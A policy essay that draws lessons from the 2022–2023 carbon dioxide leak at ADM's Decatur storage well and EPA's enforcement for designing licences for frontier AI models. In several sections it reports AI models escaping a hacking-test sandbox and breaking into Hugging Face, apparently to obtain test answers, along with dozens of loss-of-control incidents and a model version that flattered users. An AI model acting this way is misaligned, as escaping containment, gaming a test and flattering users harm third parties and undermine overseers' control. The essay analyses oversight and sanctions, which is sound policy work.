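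ADM had two deep monitoring wells at Decatur, called VW#1 and VW#2. Each reached the storage rock, more than a mile down, and also had openings just above the confining zone, the denser rock that holds the carbon dioxide in. This let ADM take samples from both depths with each well, but it also meant that a single steel tube ran through the confining zone, and fluid could move up it if the tube failed.

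ADM noticed intermittent faults in the instruments in VW#2 in September 2020, and by January 2022 every gauge in the well had malfunctioned, according to Agriculture Dive. ADM's *Description of Required Actions Identified and Completed for VW#1 and VW#2* (2025) dates the start of the leak to the same month. Brine saturated with carbon dioxide had corroded holes in the tubing, which was made of steel with 13% chromium. Fluid entered through the holes, rose inside the tubing and came out through the sampling openings above the confining zone.

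ADM failed to restore the gauges. In October 2023 it began to pull out the tubing, found it too corroded to recover whole, and plugged the well. The company says the leak ended on 3 November 2023. By then 2,670 to 3,940 tonnes of carbon dioxide had escaped, along with 18,990 to 39,300 barrels of brine. Even the higher carbon dioxide figure is less than 0.1% of the roughly 4.5 million tonnes that ADM had stored at Decatur.

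In February 2024 ADM met EPA to discuss repairing the well, and in March it found fluid above the confining zone during routine sampling. It sent the fluid to an outside laboratory and, by its own timeline, received results in late July that showed carbon dioxide. EPA inspected the site in June but says it learned of the escape in July. On 14 August it issued a notice of violation. *ADM carbon sequestration project violated Safe Drinking Water Act, per EPA* (Adams, 2024) reported that the notice raised the possibility of penalties and of terminating the permit.

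The public heard about the notice a month later, from journalists. EPA told WAND, a local television station, that its regional office does not usually publicise such notices. On 19 September EPA (2024) announced a proposed order against the company.

Within days, a noise survey in ADM's other monitoring well, VW#1, suggested that brine was moving between rock layers there too. ADM suspended injection, as Anchondo (2024) reported in *ADM pauses Illinois carbon injection as it probes second leak*. The probable cause was a set of sliding valves that had not sealed properly. Fewer than 271 barrels of brine had moved, and ADM had no data suggesting that carbon dioxide went with it. ADM, not EPA, decided to stop injection, 11 months after the company found the corrosion and six months after it found the fluid.

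### What EPA ordered

EPA issued the final order on 13 August 2025, nearly 11 months after proposing it. The agency had taken public comments until 21 October 2024 and then reviewed them along with new data. In the order, EPA alleges that ADM let fluid move into rock where the permit did not allow it and failed to monitor VW#2 as the plan required. In its August 2024 notice, EPA had also accused ADM of not following its emergency plan. In the final order, it instead told the company to carry out that plan.

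EPA's proposed order required ADM to find the cause and extent of the failure, repair the well, model where the escaped fluid would go, and fix any other well that could carry it upwards. ADM also had to report progress every two months and apply for any necessary permit changes. ADM neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The final order gave it 90 days for the permit applications, up from 30 in the proposal, and required a public web page with summaries of its reports.

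ADM left the escaped fluid where it was. The company estimated that pumping it out would take three years, recover about half of the carbon dioxide and release nearly all of that half into the air. It also relied on a model in which the fluid moves little or not at all over the next 100 years. ADM rebuilt VW#2 to sample only above the confining zone and VW#1 to sample only below it, so neither well connects the two any more.

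*EPA finalizes order on carbon leak as ADM plans to restart injections* (Anchondo, 2025) reports that EPA cleared ADM to resume injection, and the company restarted on 29 August (ADM, 2025). EPA's order took effect two weeks later, on 12 September, and ADM submitted most of the required documents the same day. The order largely recorded work the company had already done. It was still in force in May 2026, when ADM reported that EPA was reviewing the permit changes and that crews had built the pad for two new monitoring wells but not the wells.

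House Democrats Sean Casten of Illinois and Jared Huffman of California thought the order far too weak. In a letter published by Rep. Casten's office (2025), they complained that it "imposes no penalties, does not suspend ADM's permit" and leaves the existing rules unchanged. They also objected that EPA had warned permit applicants in June 2024 about steel that corrodes in carbon dioxide but had not told the public about the leak. They wanted EPA to halt injection and new approvals nationwide until it could be sure that wells were not leaking.

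EPA (2025) maintained that the leak never threatened drinking water. Nearby public water systems use Lake Decatur or wells less than 110 feet deep, and almost a mile of depth and two impermeable layers of rock separate that groundwater from the escaped fluid. These facts support EPA's claim about the water people drink today. But the law also protects deeper groundwater that people could use in future, which has a thinner margin of safety. EPA noted in its proposed order that the permit names no confining zone between the rock that received the fluid and the deepest protected aquifer.

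The complaint that EPA should have suspended the permit is weaker than the complaint that it imposed no penalty. Suspending the permit would have changed little because ADM had already stopped injecting. But ADM ran a monitoring well with failing gauges for three years, and its only losses were the repair bill and 11 months of storage, so the next operator has little reason to replace a gauge faster. The leniency had nothing to do with the change of president, since the version EPA proposed under the Biden administration had no penalty either.

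### What the permit caught and missed

| Step | Date | Time since the step before |
|---|---|---|
| ADM notices faults in the VW#2 gauges | September 2020 | – |
| All the gauges have failed; the leak begins | January 2022 | 16 months |
| ADM finds corrosion and plugs the well | October 2023 | 21 months |
| ADM finds fluid above the confining zone | March 2024 | 5 months |
| Laboratory confirms carbon dioxide; ADM tells EPA | July 2024 | 4 months |
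| EPA issues a notice of violation | August 2024 | 2 weeks |
| EPA proposes an order | September 2024 | 5 weeks |
| ADM stops injecting | September 2024 | About a week |
| EPA issues the final order | August 2025 | Nearly 11 months |
| ADM restarts injection | August 2025 | 16 days |

EPA moved quickly once it had the laboratory results. Almost all of the delay came in the 46 months between the first faulty gauge and the July report. The fluid sample taken under the monitoring plan in March 2024 did reveal the leak, but four months after it had ended.

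Several other safeguards had no effect. The Class VI rule in eCFR, the online federal rulebook, requires alarms and an automatic shut-off, but these monitor the injection well, which was working normally. The rule also requires quarterly corrosion checks, and the standard method exposes samples of the well's materials to the carbon dioxide stream. The tubing in VW#2 sat in brine full of carbon dioxide, which is much more corrosive. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) also requires an operator to stop injecting immediately if it finds evidence of danger to drinking water. ADM maintained that there was no such danger, so it kept injecting and reported the matter in the ordinary way.

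ADM's own plan listed carbon dioxide above the confining zone as one of the triggers for a recalculation. But the only recalculation on the public record is the one EPA ordered, which ADM submitted about 18 months after it found the fluid.

The broken gauges were the most useful warning, but their failure had no automatic consequence under the permit. ADM told EPA about the failures in its six-monthly reports. EPA amended the permit in December 2021, five months after the gauge just above the confining zone failed and less than two weeks before the date from which ADM counts the leak. EPA did not treat the missing measurements as a violation until August 2024.

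If the permit had required injection to stop once that gauge had been out of order for 90 days, ADM would have had to stop in October 2021. This might not have prevented the leak, since the brine that corroded the tubing was already there, but the company would have had a strong reason to pull the tubing out two years earlier than it did. An AI licence could treat missing data the same way. If a developer stops measuring what share of its traffic passes through a safeguard, that gap should have a consequence even if no one has proved that it led to harm.

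Monitoring equipment can also be the source of the danger in AI. In the Claude break-ins of 2026, the models reached real computers through the hacking tests. A monitoring plan therefore needs to cover the evaluators' access as well as the model's ordinary use.

### How often regulators use their strongest powers

The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) lets EPA terminate an injection permit for breach of any condition. Nobody appears to publish a national count of environmental permits suspended or revoked for cause. At Decatur, EPA has changed the second well's permit twice but never suspended it.

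Water discharge permits show why termination has to be rare. In 2018 about one in five facilities with an individual permit was in "significant noncompliance", EPA's term for serious violations, which include failing to submit monitoring reports. An EPA campaign to halve the rate had cut it to about one in ten by 2022, partly by following up on missing paperwork. At that rate, more than 4,000 of today's individual permits would be in significant noncompliance. Many belong to town sewage works, which no official is going to close.

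Regulators therefore rely on orders, fines and lawsuits, and the federal government has been using some of these much less. In the year after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the Justice Department filed 16 civil suits against polluters on EPA's behalf, a record low, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *Environmental Enforcement Plummets in the First Year of Trump’s Second Term*. Reuters' *US environmental enforcement by Trump’s EPA drops to record low* (2026) reports that this was 76% below the first year of Biden's term, 81% below the first year of Trump's own first term and 87% below the first year of Obama's second, which implies about 67, 84 and 123 suits in those years.

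Fines fell by less. EPA imposed $41 million in administrative penalties from January to September 2025. Michigan Public (2026) reports that this was $8 million less than in the same period under Biden and $5 million less than in Trump's first term, adjusted for inflation. The Environmental Integrity Project, a watchdog group, acknowledges that a first year is hard to judge because some cases take more than a year to settle.

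EPA disputes this. It says it concluded more civil cases than in any of the previous nine fiscal years, and in Bloomberg Government's *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden* an agency official argues that its "compliance-first" policy gets violations fixed faster. Both claims can be true, but Earthjustice's *Zeldin Wants You to Think His EPA Is Serious About Environmental Enforcement* points out that the number of cases concluded in court was the lowest in at least a decade, and that the agency has shifted towards in-house settlements, which usually carry smaller penalties. The Decatur order is one of these settlements.

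The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped* checked 24 measures, from inspections to penalties. In 2025, seven were at their weakest in 20 years and another seven were at their second weakest. According to a union survey that Hirji cites, EPA had also lost more than 200 enforcement staff in a year. All these critics oppose the administration's environmental policy, but the court filings are easy to count, and EPA did not dispute them in its reply.

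Factories' permit limits were the same in 2025 as in 2024, but the government was much less likely to sue over a breach. Enforcement of AI licences would be exposed to the same swings, and more so because a few companies would hold all the licences and any action against one would be national news.

### A ladder of sanctions for AI models

An AI authority would need sanctions it could use without shutting down a service. The table lists five, from mildest to most severe, and shows whether each works once outsiders have the model's weights.

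| Sanction | Model on the developer's computers | Model with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter monitoring | Works within days: evaluators read more logs, more often | Nobody has the logs; the authority can only test copies itself |
| Restricted functions | Works within hours: the developer switches off tools or cuts computing power per answer | Fails: anyone with a copy keeps every function |
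| Fewer users | Works if the developer can tell its users apart | Fails for existing copies |
| Suspension | Works, though users need something to switch to | Stops official downloads and some cloud services, but not private copies |
| Withdrawal | Works | Fails for existing copies |

Limiting a system to fewer users can be difficult, as the export controls of June 2026 showed. The Commerce Department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. It therefore cut off everybody, which turned a moderate sanction into a suspension.

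A licence could prevent this by making the developer build each step in advance and demonstrate it before release. The developer would show, for example, that it can limit a model to verified business customers within a day, or switch off the model's ability to run code without breaking everything else. The authority would repeat the demonstration at scheduled reviews, since a control that nobody has used for a year may no longer work.

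Going back to the previous version is another option, between restricting functions and suspending the model. OpenAI did this with the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day. If the licence required developers to keep the last approved version ready to run, most users would barely notice a suspension. This helps only when the update introduced the fault.

#### Why published weights are different

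ADM could not realistically recover its escaped carbon dioxide, but it could plug the hole, and the rock above still holds the fluid in place. Nothing similar contains a model's weights, which people can copy and pass on without the developer knowing.

The authority would still have some power over the companies involved. It could order the developer to stop distributing the model, and order websites and cloud companies under its jurisdiction to stop hosting it. Those orders would deter casual users and limit use of the largest models, which need expensive hardware to run. They would do little to stop a determined attacker or a host in another country. The authority could also fine the developer or refuse its next licence, though neither penalty would undo the leak.

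For models with published weights, the licensing decision before release therefore has to provide most of the protection. One option is to make the developer host the model for six months first, and let it publish the weights only if monitoring has found nothing serious. Monitoring would catch faults that appear in ordinary use but would give weaker evidence about what attackers could do, so evaluators would still have to fine-tune the model themselves during the six months. Researchers and small companies that depend on open models would have to wait half a year for each one.

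### The emergency shutdown bill

On 23 July 2026, days after news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a House bill on emergency shutdowns with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Developers of the most powerful models would have to build in a "kill switch". In certain emergencies, including a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down its model or otherwise limit it.

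The fines would reach $2 million a day for lacking the switch and $20 million a day, or about $7.3 billion a year, for disobeying an order. The daily maximum for disobedience is 20 times that in the FRONTIER Act. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the same department, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, one of the bill's backers, argued that no existing law guarantees that developers can shut their systems down.

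That is a real gap, and the requirement to have a working switch may be more valuable than the power to order its use. The power to "limit" a model also matters, because it gives officials an option short of a shutdown. But the department can issue the order only in an emergency. With a smaller problem, it would be in the same position as EPA with the broken gauges, aware of a fault but without a proportionate sanction.

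Somebody also has to notice the emergency. Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it before it was known that the agent was a combination of OpenAI's models, one of them unreleased. The attack came from an internal OpenAI evaluation, so a deployment licence would not have covered it. A switch that worked on OpenAI's internal models would have been useful if staff had been watching.

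A developer cannot comply with a shutdown order for weights it has already published. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would have to either exempt published models, which are the hardest to control, or treat the shutdown requirement as a ban on publishing the most powerful ones. If Congress means to ban publication, it should say so in the law rather than leave the question to an agency's rules on shutdown switches.

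### Switching off a service that people need

An official who suspends a popular model causes visible harm the same day. Hospitals and companies lose working software, and the official's name is in the news. If the official does nothing, the harm may never happen, and if it does, the developer will share the blame. Suspension may also lead users to switch to a model with worse safeguards, and it ends the logs that could help explain what went wrong.

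Decatur had a small version of this problem. ADM had stored an average of about half a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year up to the end of 2022. If its ethanol plant kept running at that rate during the 11-month pause, more than 400,000 tonnes went into the air instead of the ground. The leak itself had moved at most 3,940 tonnes from one deep layer of rock to another. A regulator that cares about the climate as well as groundwater has good reason to use suspensions sparingly.

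In 1992 the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite described an "enforcement pyramid" that lets regulators escape this bind. An agency that can only revoke a licence will almost never do so, and companies know it. If it instead starts with warnings and moves up through fines and restrictions, it can use the lower levels often, and companies take those seriously because harsher penalties can follow. EPA used the middle of the pyramid at Decatur. Revocation was never much of a threat, since the permit had already stayed in force through three years of failing gauges.

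Making some of the steps automatic would take the decision away from an official who has every reason to put it off. Take the agent from the earlier example, whose licence triggers a reassessment when an evaluator finds four or more serious violations in a month's sample of 50,000 logs. The licence could attach these consequences:

- On the day of the finding, the evaluator draws another 50,000 logs from the same month.
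- If that sample also has four or more violations, the developer must switch off the agent's newest tools within a week.
- If the next month's sample fails too, the agent is limited to existing business customers.
- After a third bad month, the developer must go back to the previous version, unless the authority publishes a decision not to require it.

The order of the steps matters because of false alarms. An agent that behaves exactly as forecast would fail a monthly sample about 2% of the time. With 30 such agents under licence, that makes about seven false alarms a year, and an authority that suspended a harmless model each time would soon lose its powers. Requiring a second failed sample cuts the expected number to about one every eight years. But an agent five times worse than its forecast would fail both samples only a little more than half the time, and would otherwise keep running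 until it was caught in a later month.

The last step would also make the sanction apply unless an official acted to prevent it and gave reasons under their own name, whereas under most permits an official has to act to impose one. An authority under political pressure could still publish a waiver every time, as EPA did with its "no action assurance" for stormwater permits, but outsiders could at least count the waivers.

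Automatic sanctions also give a developer a reason to look less hard for problems. ADM's report of July 2024 supplied the evidence for EPA's notice two weeks later. If the company had lost its permit because of such a report, the next operator might have been slower to test the fluid. Automatic sanctions should therefore be triggered by outsiders' measurements and by missing data, because a developer cannot avoid either trigger by staying quiet. An incident that the developer reports promptly should instead go to human reviewers, who can take the promptness into account.

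## Arguments against licensing models, and the alternatives

A licence with sensible triggers, prompt reviews and workable sanctions could still be the wrong tool. Critics expect licensing to protect the largest companies and give officials a political weapon. They also point out that it would not cover what happens inside the companies or bind foreign developers. Some critics would regulate the developer instead of the model, and others would rely on lawsuits or disclosure.

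### Protecting the market leaders

Companies sometimes gain control of the officials who regulate them, which political scientists call regulatory capture. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new major long-distance airline. Allyn's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports a similar worry among critics that proposals to slow AI development could entrench the leading laboratories just as others try to catch up.

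The leading AI companies are also helping to write the rules. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the law would copy the main state laws into federal law, override the states and strengthen CAISI. A strong CAISI would be useful to everyone, but a company that helps design a test will probably find it easier to pass than its rivals will.

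Supporters of licensing reply that the cost of training is already the leading companies' main protection from competitors. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would let regulators decide whether to authorise the release of high-risk models, but only for the five to ten largest companies. He expected each of their training runs to cost billions of dollars, with compliance a small part of the total. The argument fails if cheaper methods let small companies reach the frontier, and Belfield acknowledges that his case depends on continued growth in computing power.

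The airline board also decided whether the public needed another airline, so existing airlines could argue that it did not. An AI authority does not need that power, and a law could limit the authority to questions of safety. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) suggests further protections for newcomers, including requirements that rise with a model's abilities, free compliance software and grants for academic developers.

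Models with published weights give users a free alternative to the leading developers' products, and a licence that few open models could get would remove that competition. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, has called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment in frontier development. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes this and notes that Ball now works for OpenAI, which sells access to closed models.

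### Political and secret use

Ball also criticises licensing by unwritten rules. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model approved that June. The administration then lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models in under three weeks, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile". Even a writer who had backed every serious attempt at reviewable oversight objected, describing export control in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* as the "fastest and least answerable instrument" available to the government.

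The Center for American Progress imagines how a president could abuse such a system. Officials might secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. They might hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The Pentagon had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February, so suspicion about the June controls was reasonable even if the security concern was real.

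All this happened without a licensing law, so rejecting one would not remove officials' power to restrict models. A statute could require published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override for any restriction on a model, whichever law officials use. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that approval rules modelled on those for aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors would be constitutional. If so, a licensing law would be more likely to survive in court, but officials could still misuse it.

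Reassessment makes the problem worse in one respect, because a review every six months gives officials two chances a year to put pressure on a developer over each model, while a one-off approval gives them only one. If a licence narrows automatically when the authority is late, a hostile official can hurt a company by delaying its review, without refusing anything. The law would therefore need to let the developer ask a court to order a decision and, if the delay had no good reason, to restore the full licence.

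Lorica (2026), who puts the odds of an AI catastrophe fairly low, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* who would set the criteria for judging a model safe enough. The question has no easy answer yet, since METR could not say with confidence whether Anthropic's models had crossed one of the company's own thresholds. When measurements are this vague, an official's judgement and politics have more influence on the decision.

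### Harm before release: the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a court complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They reached five customer datasets. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its testing.

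A deployment licence would not have covered this incident, even though one of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol and the administration had approved the broad launch of GPT-5.6 about a week before Hugging Face announced the attack. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident either. According to KQED, the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes this kind of safety test. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that laboratories can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside a test.

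In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else can use them, and never to release some of them. They also think companies may release less to keep an advantage over competitors. A licence required only for release would add to the incentive to keep models in-house, since internal use would need no permission.

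One reply is to define deployment more broadly. Stix and colleagues read more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU, and found that most could be interpreted to cover more than public or commercial release. Some expressly included internal use. Belfield would require a risk assessment before training begins, with official approval of particular training runs as a later step.

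Neither reply quite fits the Hugging Face case. Developers test a model's hacking skills to find out how dangerous it is, so an authority can't demand the results before it allows the test. It could instead approve the testing environment, including how the developer isolates it, who watches the agents and how quickly the agents can be stopped. The same arrangements apply to every model the company tests, so a licence for the developer suits them better than a licence for each model.

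### Foreign models with published weights

The best models with published weights are Chinese and some months behind the best American ones. An American licence can bind a foreign company that sells a hosted service in the United States, but it has little effect on weights that anyone can download from abroad. Tighter trade rules may not help much. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the United States cannot use export controls to stop frontier AI from spreading.

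If a licensing authority permanently keeps a dangerous hacking ability out of American models, but a foreign model with published weights acquires it six months later, the licence has delayed the danger by six months. The usefulness of that delay depends on the type of danger. In a discussion of the Mythos model, Lawfare suggests that a few weeks of warning might have been enough for defenders against hacking, whereas vaccines and stockpiles of equipment take far longer. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that efforts to keep models away from attackers could divert money from repairing the weak computer systems they attack.

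This objection refutes any claim that a national licence can permanently keep dangerous abilities from attackers, but it is much weaker against licensing for other purposes. The existence of a Chinese model does not make people who rely on an American chatbot for medical advice any safer, and a company whose agents misuse passwords needs supervision whatever its foreign rivals do. Reassessment would also give defenders early warning, because an ability that evaluators find in a licensed model will probably appear in downloadable models some months later.

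### How far the carbon storage comparison holds

The case for copying parts of a Class VI permit depends on frontier models being similar to carbon storage wells. Four differences between them affect that case, some weakening it and others strengthening it.

ADM could map the area above the carbon dioxide it stored at Decatur, but people use a popular AI model in most countries and for more purposes than anyone could list. An AI authority therefore cannot copy the area of review, which depends on a bounded site. Monitoring may be easier, however, because the developer of a hosted model can record every request, whereas ADM could take samples only where it had drilled. When a model's weights are published, there is no site and no operator to monitor its use, which seriously weakens the case for reassessment.

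Engineers know the equations for fluid moving through rock, and the pressure in ADM's well was within 7% of its forecast. Forecasts of what a new AI model can do are much less accurate. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that could beat many larger frontier models at coding. Poor forecasts make the first approval less trustworthy, which strengthens the case for re-examining it. They also make the re-examination less reliable, because an authority without a firm forecast has trouble recognising an unexpected result.

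A plume may move a few hundred yards a year, so EPA could take five months to modify ADM's permit without much risk. AI changes faster, which makes reassessment more necessary, but a review that took as long as EPA's might end after the developer had replaced the model. The developer's security, testing methods and staff change more slowly, so findings about them would stay useful for longer.

EPA oversees many operators and was reviewing applications for 142 wells in September 2026, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the AI frontier. A small authority could know each of these companies well, which would make frequent reassessment practical. But each company would be so important that officials would hesitate to suspend its licence, and the authority would have few others to compare it with.

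The comparison is stronger on how risk can change after approval. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a drug that has left the factory cannot usually become riskier because of what its maker does next, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight. A carbon storage well is like a bank in this respect, as ADM's failing gauges and corroded tubing showed, and so is a hosted model that its developer keeps changing. A drug licence is a poorer guide, although an old drug can still need reassessment when doctors discover a side effect, as they did with Vioxx.

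### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies that spend above a set amount. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They prefer this to a threshold based on training computation because nobody agrees on what to count. A law would have to say, for example, whether to include computation used to produce artificial training data, or a run that crashed and had to restart. Two states could give different answers, so the same model could be covered in one and not in the other.

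A spending threshold also avoids arguments about when an updated model becomes a new one. The developer would report at regular intervals on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or using. Between reports, it would have to disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in ability or a substantial risk of severe harm, such as releasing a model or connecting an old one to a new system.

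The paper leaves open how strict the rules should be. The mildest rules would only require companies to disclose information. Stricter ones could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or outside auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with constant inspections and operating licences.

A company might try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. They admit that they lack a very good answer to dangerous abilities spreading to cheaper models. A spending threshold also shares a weakness that Governor Gavin Newsom identified when he vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024. He said that rules for only the largest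 and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security".

### Suing after harm

Governments can also sue after something goes wrong. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, nearly four months after the company disclosed its part in it. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards.

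The civil penalties are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents and held both defendants liable, the total would be $400,000. Counting every misled customer could make it far larger. The order to change practices probably matters more than the penalties, since it could work like a licence condition, but the public will have to wait for the case to end or for a judge to grant an early order.

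Officials with a subpoena may learn things that a company leaves out of its voluntary reports. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed 27.

California had to rely on general law. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) compares this habit to the shortcuts programmers take to finish software on time, which become harder to fix as others build on them. The paper recommends that Congress create an expert agency, whereas Lorica would normally use existing laws for each industry. His approach avoids a new authority with power over every model, but a hospital regulator, for example, has no reason to inspect OpenAI's test environment.

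Insurance could bring some scrutiny before an accident, because an insurer that would have to pay for the damage has reason to inspect the company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours insurance over newer market schemes because it is a mature industry with experienced firms. But insurers are best at assessing risks with a long record of claims, and frontier AI has almost none. A catastrophe could also cost more than the developer and its insurer could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter the developer less than it should.

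### Disclosure and outside audits

Disclosure has the widest political support of these options. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A company can update its framework within weeks, while changing a regulation may take an authority years.

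Disclosure leaves officials with little they can do when it reveals a problem, since the California and New York laws, as Just Security notes, do not even let them require substantive fixes. It also works only for events that the law names, and SB 53 did not cover the event at Hugging Face.

Outside auditors can find out more than a company reports, but they need time and access. After the break-in, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another testing organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, by METR's estimate, a full inquiry into the causes of such an incident could take weeks or months. Auditors could publish basic facts sooner, but nobody would have to act on them.

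### Comparing them on four tests

The table compares these approaches with a reassessed model licence. The last row is a combination of the first two.

| Approach | Speed of response | Official workload | Preventing irreversible harm | Resistance to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model licence with reassessment | Days for automatic steps, months for full reviews | High | Good before release, poor for internal use | Poor without published criteria and appeals |
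| Developer regulation | Depends on the powers in the law | Moderate, since there are few companies | Can cover tests and internal use | Poor if one decision can stop all of a company's models |
| Liability | Months or years | Low until a case begins | Poor, except by deterrence | Good, because a judge decides, though officials choose whom to sue |
| Disclosure and audits | Days for reports, but no power to act | Low to moderate | Poor, unless bad publicity stops the developer | Good, because nobody can withhold permission |
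| Developer licence with model triggers | As for a model licence, including tests | High | Good, except for foreign published weights | Poor without limits on company-wide sanctions |

Liability and disclosure rules give officials no permission to withhold, which makes the rules hard to abuse but also means they cannot prevent much. The choice between these rules and licensing therefore depends largely on whether a person fears abuse of power or harm from models more. Someone like Lorica, who thinks catastrophe unlikely, can reasonably prefer disclosure and lawsuits. Someone who expects models to help make a pathogen within a few years will want a decision before release, because no later court judgment could undo the harm. Disclosure is worth having either way, but it would need careful limits. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* warns that a hostile government could take over a reporting system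 that companies had built voluntarily.

### A developer licence with model triggers

Under the combined design, every company above the spending threshold would need a licence to develop and use frontier models. The licence would have two parts. The company part would cover security, test environments, monitoring, incident reporting and internal use of models, and the authority would review it every year. The model part would list each released model with its forecasts and restrictions, and a trigger would reopen only the affected entry.

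If an update made one model flatter its users, the authority would reassess only that model's entry in the licence. An escape from a test environment would lead it to reassess the company part, even if no one was hurt. After the July break-in, the authority could have stopped OpenAI's hacking tests until the company showed it could contain them, without taking ChatGPT offline. A coalition of states led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026) asked OpenAI to do this voluntarily. If some of the 80 or more incidents in California's complaint happened before July, a duty to report them might have led to action before the break-in.

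The extra coverage need not add much work. The earlier estimate was 66,000 hours a year for 30 models reviewed every six months. If there were eight developers and a yearly review of each took 2,000 hours, that would add 16,000 hours. But reviewers would no longer have to examine the same security and monitoring again for each model. If this cut a model review from 500 hours to 200, the 60 reviews would take 18,000 fewer hours. The total would be 64,000 hours, or 40 reviewers instead of 41. Nobody has measured these review times, so the safer conclusion is that the workload would be similar.

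A developer licence also gives officials more power over a company than a model licence does, because revoking it would stop every model at once. From an administration already fighting Anthropic, that would be a much more serious threat than a restriction on two models. The law could let officials immediately sanction only the model or activity that triggered the sanctions, and require them to prove their case in court before suspending the whole licence.
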